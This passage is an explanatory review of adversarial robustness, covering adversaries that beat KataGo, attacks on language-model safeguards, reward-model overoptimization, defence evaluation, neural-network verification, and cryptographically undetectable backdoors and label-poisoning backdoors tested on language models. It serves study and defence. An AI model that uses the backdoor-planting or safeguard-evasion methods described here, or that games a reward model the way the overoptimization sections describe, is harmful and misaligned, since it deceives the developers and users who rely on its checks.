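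The training label for each position is the result of the game it came from. If neither copy of KataGo can capture a certain kind of weak group, the group usually survives and its owner often wins. The network can therefore predict the results of its own games accurately and still misjudge the same position against an opponent who can capture the group.

An attacker can change any pixel of an image, but a Go player can add only one stone per turn and depends on the program's replies to reach a particular position. Go also has no perturbation budget within which the true label stays the same, since one stone can change who is winning. Before each move, KataGo searches through possible continuations instead of relying on a single judgement, and the network typically evaluates one more position with each "visit" in the search. An error makes KataGo lose only if the search fails to correct it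 in time.

### Weak players that beat a superhuman program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs solely to beat KataGo. These adversaries could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't access its weights or gradients. The first one got KataGo to end the game too early by passing, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. After the researchers barred KataGo from passing too early, this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

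They then trained a second adversary against the patched program, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits per move, which takes over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

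This adversary leads KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when KataGo can no longer save the stones.

The adversary is a poor Go player that amateurs can beat, but people can learn its strategy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and then won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

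Ordinary strong play is much less effective against KataGo. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it by two games to one with a two-stone head start, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Before the match he said that humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game", as Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. The two results involve different versions of KataGo, but a gap this large means that a program's playing strength is a poor guide to how it copes with an opponent that looks for its errors.

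### Why self-play misses the error

KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that the fault lies in how convolutional networks combine information. Each layer combines information only from neighbouring points, so the network could count the empty points around a group by adding up partial counts along its stones. This works for a branching group, but in a ring the partial counts could keep circulating and include the same points repeatedly, making the group look safer than it is. Large rings are rare in ordinary games, so the mistake would hardly affect the training loss.

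Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested part of this explanation in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by building a Go program with a vision transformer, which can combine information from distant points directly. The program reached roughly the level of top professionals at 32,768 visits, but an adversary fine-tuned against it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings. Even the original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against the new program at 512 visits. Because that adversary loses to amateurs, it should almost never beat a professional-level program, so the transformer and KataGo's network probably share a flaw.

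Convolution therefore can't be the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore the moves that would expose its errors. Self-play corrects an error only if one copy of the network exploits it when playing the other.

### Repairs that hold until the next attack

To fix this weakness, KataGo's developers began in December 2022 to start 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning against networks that used even a little search. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings but in a slightly different way.

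Tseng and colleagues repeated the attack on a later KataGo network that had received over twice as much of this training. They also tried a more thorough defence, alternating for nine rounds between training KataGo against an adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
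| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Each program in the table faced an adversary adapted to it, and some adversaries trained longer than others, so small differences between rows mean little. In the nine-round experiment, each version of KataGo learned to beat the adversaries it had already met, at least when it used some search. The next adversary then won by changing the ring's size or position, or the stones inside it. People find these variants about equally easy to defend against. KataGo seems to have learned a list of dangerous shapes rather than the general fact that a surrounded ring can die.

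Training against one known attack takes little computation. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. But an attacker needs only one attack that works, and training the last adversary took 26% of the computation used to train the program it beat. A different adversary took under 5% and won 81% of games at 512 visits, though only 4% at 4,096. The defences made attacks harder, and Wang and colleagues consider it plausible that with much more adversarial training, beating KataGo in this way could require too much computation to be practical.

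Both groups also suggest training against a varied population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares such methods in another two-player setting. The methods produced players that were harder to exploit than one trained without an opponent, but a newly trained opponent still learned to beat every player more than half the time.

KataGo has since released a transformer network of its own, which AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, describes as significantly stronger. There seems to be no published test of it against trained adversaries. In August 2026, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people can now beat the best programs by playing deliberately bizarre moves, even when the programs get a nine-stone head start. The news story, 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), gives no game records to support his claim, though the claim is consistent with the earlier experiments.

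### Does size make language models robust?

A language model acts as a classifier when it labels an email as spam or legitimate, and in effect also when it answers some requests and refuses others. Attackers construct text that makes the model choose the wrong label or answer a request the developer wants it to refuse.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe et al., 2024) varied model size and the amount of computation used for adversarial training and for attacks. Without safety training, larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. Attack success rose smoothly as attackers used more computation, against both ordinary and adversarially trained models, with no sign of levelling off.

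They fixed the attack's success rate and plotted the attacker's computation against the defender's, both on logarithmic scales. For spam detection, the slope was below 1. With a slope of 0.5, for instance, if a defender used four times as much computation for adversarial training, the attacker would need only twice as much to keep the same success rate. If both sides quadrupled their computation, the attack would succeed more often. At the sizes they studied, attackers therefore gained more from added computation than defenders did.

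But the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. Howe and colleagues point out that if this continued, attacking a large enough adversarially trained model would take more computation than defending it. Larger models also needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given robustness, although they used more computation overall because each example took more to process. These trends were measured over a limited range of model sizes, and the point at which attacking would take more computation than defending is an extrapolation.

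*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures how much computation it takes to get past a model's safeguards. It compares the 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameter versions of Qwen 2.5, an openly available language model. Larger versions generally took more computation to attack, but they weren't correspondingly more robust, and the benefit of size varied with the type of attack. Some of the extra computation is needed just to run a larger model, which doesn't move the model's boundary. Requiring more computation also deters only attackers who don't have enough of it.

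### More computation for each answer

A defender can also spend more computation on each answer. When KataGo searched more, the second adversary's win rate fell from 97% to 72%, but this took about 2,400 times as many visits, while the adversary stayed at 600 visits per move.

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that when two such models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, reasoned for longer, the share of successful attacks fell towards zero in many tasks. The researchers hadn't trained the models against these attacks or adapted the reasoning to them, so the extra computation was a fairly general defence, though it didn't help in some important cases.

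*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning also made smaller, openly available models more robust, but only when attackers couldn't access the intermediate steps. When they could, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. A likely reason is that each additional step is another output that can go wrong, and an attacker can't use those errors if the steps are hidden.

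*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the components of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. In its experiments, extra computation added the most robustness to models that were already fairly robust, for example through adversarial training, and differences in model size didn't explain the results. Reasoning can therefore add to robust training but probably can't replace it. Randomized smoothing similarly depends on how robust its base classifier already is.

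These experiments don't establish how robust the strongest models of 2026 are, because the two OpenAI models date from 2024 and 7 billion parameters is small by current standards. There is even less evidence on models that combine images and text, but CLIP matched Salvatore and colleagues' noise images to a description of a bedroom, which suggests that training on captions doesn't by itself remove the problem.

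### Finding errors without an attacker

All of these failures involve someone who wants the system to fail, but any process that searches for high-scoring inputs will also find inputs that score higher than they should. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that the freedom that lets learning systems discover superhuman strategies also lets them satisfy a reward as written while violating its intent.

Developers of language models routinely run such a search. They train a reward model to predict which of two responses a person would prefer, then use its score as a stand-in for human judgement. They can use the score for best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, or for reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

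Suppose response quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model measures it perfectly for all but one response in 10,000. Each exception has a quality of −5 but gets a score of 10. A test on 1,000 random responses would have a 90% chance of missing every exception. But best-of-n picks an exception whenever the sample contains one.

| Responses to choose from | Chance of picking an exception | Average quality of the chosen response |
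|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1% | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 63% | −1.7 |

The average score rises with each row, while the quality rises and then collapses. The reward model is as accurate in the last row as in the first. Only the strength of the search changes, and nobody is trying to fool the reward model.

The collapse in the table comes from rare errors that are large and tied to bad responses. If the score were instead the quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of the same size, the best-scoring of 1,000 responses would have an average quality of 2.3, compared with 3.2 for a perfect judge. Its score would average twice its quality, but searching through more responses would still improve the quality.

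### The measured curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in language models. Using people would have required too many judgements, so they used a "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, optimised responses against the proxies, and scored those responses with the gold model. Past a certain point, further optimisation lowered the gold score, under both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning.

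They measured the strength of the optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence K, which says how far the optimised model has moved from the original. It is the average, over the optimised model's responses, of the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each response has become. For best-of-n sampling, K is taken as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.4 for n = 10 and 8.0 for n = 8,192. With d = √K, the gain in gold score under reinforcement learning follows the curve

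R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. The curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at exp(α/β), which is e, or about 2.7, times as far. In terms of K, optimising about 7.4 times past the peak would therefore erase the whole gain, whatever the values of α and β.

Some newer methods train the language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues found that the same curve fits these methods, with another language model, GPT-4, as the judge of quality. The problem therefore remains without a separate reward model, presumably because the comparisons still cover only a small part of what the model can write.

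### How much data buys how much optimisation

The original study didn't find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the quality of each response as an independent normal variable with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons, the gain is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

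where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

Both limits follow from the fact that the largest of N normal variables is on average about σ√(2 log N) above the mean. A divergence of K allows roughly as much selection as picking the best of e^K responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any others, so a search can't usefully choose among them. If p is 1, raising M from 600 to 300,000 raises the second limit only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

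They tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used it to choose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold score grew almost exactly in line with √(log M), which accounted for 99.2% of the variation for the smallest proxy. Plain log M accounted for 99.0%, too close to tell which is the better description for that proxy. With noiseless labels, √(log M) was the better fit for the larger proxies. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse.

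The theorem explains why the gain stops rising but not why it then falls. Its matching lower bound uses an ideal proxy, which scores each response by its expected quality given the comparisons. These scores don't overestimate quality on average, so optimising them harder can't reduce the expected quality. Trained reward models aren't ideal, and their errors outside the training data cause the decline. The experiment also measured only the peak of each curve, and used the gold model's scores to find it.

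Developers who rely on human judgement have no gold model for deciding when to stop. Aouad and colleagues recommend a divergence of about log(pM), up to a constant factor, where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of responses in the data that are relevant to the prompt. For 300,000 comparisons, log(pM) is 12.6 if every response is relevant. If only 1% are, it is 8.0, equivalent to choosing the best of about 8,000 responses. Using the rule therefore requires an estimate of how far the comparisons carry over to new prompts, as well as the number of comparisons.

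## What can testing establish about a learned boundary?

A reward model can pass a test on 1,000 random responses and still contain errors that a search for high scores will find. Checking whether a classifier has wide margins, which is what "smooth" means here, poses a similar problem. Researchers can test random inputs, search for inputs that cause errors, or try to prove that no such inputs exist within a given distance, and these methods support very different conclusions.

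### Random test inputs

Suppose a classifier makes no errors on 10,000 inputs drawn at random from the natural distribution. If its true error rate were 0.03%, the probability of this result would be 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. This gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.03%. In general, n tests without an error give an upper limit of about 3/n on the error rate, so it takes about three million tests to show that errors are rarer than one in a million. The limit applies to any classifier in any number of dimensions, as long as nobody used the test inputs to train or choose it and future inputs come from the same distribution.

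This result does not show where the remaining errors lie. On the high-dimensional sphere, even errors this rare must be close to almost every input. Two classifiers can also have the same test results and completely different robust accuracy. Suppose classifier A labels CIFAR-10 images well and withstands every ℓ∞ change of 1/255. Classifier B gives the same answers, except that it switches to a different label whenever 40 particular pixel values match a secret pattern of odd and even. Changing each of those values by at most 1/255 can make any image fit the pattern. If odd and even values are equally common and independent, a natural image fits it with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. The chance that 10,000 test images reveal any difference between A and B is about one in 100 million.

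But anyone who knows the pattern can make any image fit it by changing at most 40 values by one brightness step each. B therefore has a robust accuracy of zero at a budget of 1/255, even though its clean accuracy is practically the same as A's. Testing B on images with random noise wouldn't reveal this weakness either, because a noisy image is just as unlikely to fit the pattern.

### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

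When a search finds an adversarial example, anyone can confirm the error by running the classifier on it, but a search that finds none may have been too weak. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe this as an asymmetry in which one successful attack defeats a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

Many attacks fail because of gradient masking, where the gradient gives no useful direction towards a nearby boundary. Suppose a network with two labels gives the correct one a score 5 points higher than the other, which corresponds to a probability of 99.3%. An attack can follow the gradient of the loss from there. If the designer multiplies all the scores by 1,000, the boundary stays in the same place, but the computer rounds the probability to exactly 1. The loss and its gradient are then zero, so a gradient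 attack never changes the input and the network looks robust. Dividing the scores by 1,000 makes the attack work again.

Gradients can also vanish by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes networks trained on voting data that were so confident after ordinary training that rounding made their gradients zero. This made attacks fail until they used a different loss.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers claimed that the defences could withstand attackers with full access to the network, but offered no proof. Seven relied on hidden gradients. Some of these processed the image with a step that has no usable gradient, such as rounding. The researchers ran this step normally to get the network's answer, but computed the gradient as if the step left the image unchanged. Other defences changed the image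 or the network at random, so the researchers averaged the gradient over many random draws. A third group used computations so long that the gradient became extremely small or extremely large, so the researchers searched over a different set of variables.

With these methods, they reduced the accuracy of six of the seven defences to between 0% and 9%, not counting any added adversarial training. In those six, the boundary was still within the budget of nearly every image. The seventh defence kept 55% accuracy on MNIST, but the researchers argue that its principle offers no protection and that only imperfections in practice stopped the ideal attack. The two defences that didn't hide gradients both used adversarial training. One of them, by Madry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031.

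Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs that an attack is failing because of hidden gradients:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps.
- An attacker who sees only the network's answers does better than one with full access.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images, although it could replace the whole picture.
- Random sampling finds errors that the gradient attack misses.
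- A larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.

*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that some defences hide their gradients without showing the usual signs. It was objecting to researchers who had begun to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound.

### Adaptive attacks and AutoAttack

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a checklist for evaluating defences that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019. The checklist recommends using adaptive attacks (attacks designed for a particular defence), trying several kinds, and checking that each has run long enough to converge.

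AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein, standardizes part of this testing by combining four attacks with fixed settings. Two of them follow the gradients of different losses and adjust their own step sizes. The third looks for the nearest point on the boundary, and the fourth searches at random without using gradients, so masked gradients can't affect it. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), Croce and Hein re-evaluated more than 50 defended models and found many cases where earlier tests had overestimated robust accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes that the RobustBench leaderboard still uses AutoAttack as its standard tool.

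Fixed settings make results comparable, but they can't suit every defence. The "ensemble everything everywhere" defence did well against AutoAttack without any adversarial training. It makes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, classifies them using several layers of a network, and combines the results with a rule called CrossMax. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained it with its designers' code and attacked it with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. In the table, each attack below the 500-step one includes the changes in the rows above it.

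| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Gradient attack with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Constructed against a version with plain averaging instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Further adjustments, including a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

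The last figures come from only 100 test images, so they could be off by several points in either direction, but that can't explain a 50-point drop on CIFAR-10. None of the techniques was new.

They also checked whether the original evaluation could have detected a weak defence. They retrained the network's last layer so that every input was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack on it. The attack found one only 60% of the time, so its failures on the real defence were weak evidence of robustness.

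Successful attacks need checking too. An earlier version of the re-evaluation had a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the budget. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the bug. For the corrected version, the researchers saved their adversarial examples to disk and measured them with a separate program.

Some defences survive adaptive attacks. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One of them had seemed robust only because its gradients were hard for attacks to use, but another, which reconstructs more realistic images, lost little accuracy under the same attacks. Surviving adaptive attacks is better evidence of robustness than a good AutoAttack score, but a stronger attack may still exist.

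### What a certificate covers

A certificate covers only one input and one kind of change up to a set size, such as every ℓ∞ change of up to 2/255 to one photograph of a frog. It doesn't cover other photographs, or the same photograph rotated by a few degrees, because rotation can change many pixels by more than 2/255.

Random testing can estimate how often a network labels an image correctly with a certificate. If a verifier checks 10,000 random test images, the share that meet this standard is within about one percentage point of the share among all natural images, with 95% confidence. Certifying a new image still requires a new proof.

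Lipschitz and smoothing certificates take relatively little computation, but they can fail to certify an input whose margin is wide enough. Exact verification avoids this problem because, given enough time, it either proves that no counterexample exists or finds one.

### Why exact verification is hard

A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, one for each combination of active and inactive units that can occur. Checking a single piece is easy, but even a network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, conceivable combinations.

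Verifiers avoid checking most of them by computing bounds. Suppose an input x lies between −1 and 1, and a network's score is

f(x) = 1.5 − σ(x) − σ(−x),

where σ is the ReLU function. Each of the two ReLU terms lies between 0 and 1, so the score is at least −0.5. That isn't enough to prove that the score is always positive. The verifier can then split the problem at x = 0. If x is positive, σ(−x) is zero and the score is at least 0.5. The same holds if x is negative, because σ(x) is then zero. This completes the proof.

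In a large network, the verifier may have to split many units. Each split can double the number of cases, so 40 splits could produce about a trillion cases.

Probably no verifier can be fast on every network. The 3-SAT problem asks whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables, and no known method is fast for every such problem. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark that turns these problems into small ReLU networks. A problem with v variables and c conditions becomes a network with only c + 2v hidden units, which has a counterexample exactly when the conditions have a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly. Individual cases can still be easy. Four verifiers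 solved all 100 of the benchmark's problems, which had up to 100 variables each.

### How large a network can be verified?

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties set for this network, though some were easier to prove because they allowed changes to only a few pixels. On two CIFAR-100 networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the same verifier settled 160 of 200 problems by proof or counterexample, within 100 seconds each. The α,β-CROWN team had proposed these problems itself, after removing those that a simple method could prove.

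How much a verifier can prove depends on the type of network as well as its size. On two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties at a perturbation budget of 1/255. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the images with known adversarial examples, so the benchmark could hardly expose a false proof. As for size, the 7-billion-parameter language model mentioned earlier is about 50 times larger than VGG-16.

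Networks are easier to verify when they are trained with verification in mind. Ladner and colleagues report results for such networks on 10,000 test images, with up to 1,000 seconds per image.

| Network and ℓ∞ budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
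| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

The wider network in the second row has a lower certified accuracy than the one above it, but it may not be less robust. If all the undecided images were robust, its robust accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the other network.

At the usual budget of 8/255, the certified accuracy is about half the 74% robust accuracy that Bartoldson and colleagues' network reached under attack. Different networks produced these figures, so the gap doesn't show how many adversarial examples the attacks missed.

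Verifiers are programs too, and can have bugs. The organisers recorded 94 incorrect results from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. Some of these errors were invalid counterexamples rather than false proofs. Vibecheck, which finished second, had none, although its developers created it in two months with an AI coding tool. Even a correct proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, but real networks round their numbers, and rounding can change the answer for an input extremely close to the boundary. The organisers would eventually like verifiers to produce proofs that other programs can check.

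### Faults that no efficient test can find

Classifier B, with its secret pattern of odd and even values, passes every realistic random test. But anyone who reads its code can see the pattern, and a few altered images might reveal it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) used cryptography to build faults that are much harder to find.

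"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can slightly change any application, for instance the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it. This planted fault is called a backdoor, and each altered application is an adversarial example.

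Their first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. In effect, the altered classifier checks whether small details of the input contain a valid signature, and changes its answer if they do. If the signature scheme is secure, someone without the key who can only submit inputs and observe the answers can't efficiently find even one input on which the altered and original classifiers differ. Seeing altered inputs doesn't help them construct new ones either. This holds even if the original classifier is perfectly robust and the altered one has an adversarial example near every input.

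Someone who inspects the network itself might still notice the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger result for two simple learning methods, in which the network computes random features of the input and training only determines how to combine them. The company follows the prescribed training method on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient test can distinguish the result from a network trained without tampering, even if the test uses all the weights and the training data.

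The proof for the random Fourier features method assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The proof for neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units assumes that it is hard to find a fully connected group hidden in a large random network of points. Most researchers believe these assumptions, but nobody has proved them. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the stronger result extends to other popular training methods.

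"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes its results as a significant obstacle to certifying robustness. But a backdoor that can't be detected even by inspecting the network's weights isn't possible for every training method. Suppose an efficient verifier can certify most inputs for honestly trained networks. It can't certify those inputs for a backdoored network that has adversarial examples within the same radius of them, so it would distinguish the backdoored network from an honest one. Training networks to be easy to verify therefore offers some protection against backdoors triggered by changes that the certificates cover.

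A user can also try to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Randomized smoothing, for example, would scramble the pattern in classifier B. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a similar method works when the user knows how large the backdoor's changes are, but a company that knows about the noise can design a backdoor that uses larger changes. Further training may not help either, since their signature-based backdoors can survive it. The user could instead require the company to prove that it trained the network correctly, using random numbers it didn't choose. This takes considerably more computation and is harder to arrange when the company also designs the training method.

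A later reply, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), shows that one common way of planting backdoors can't provide this kind of secrecy. It considers attackers who influence a model only through the labels of some training examples. For the backdoor to work, the model must learn the rule that distinguishes the attacker's trigger inputs from other inputs during training. A defender with as many labelled examples can learn the same rule by repeating the training, so the attacker can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

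Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the secret rule rose together when the rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. The result doesn't contradict the theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues, which concern an attacker who tampers with the random numbers or modifies the classifier directly. It assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of the triggers, which are hard to obtain if nobody knows that a backdoor exists.
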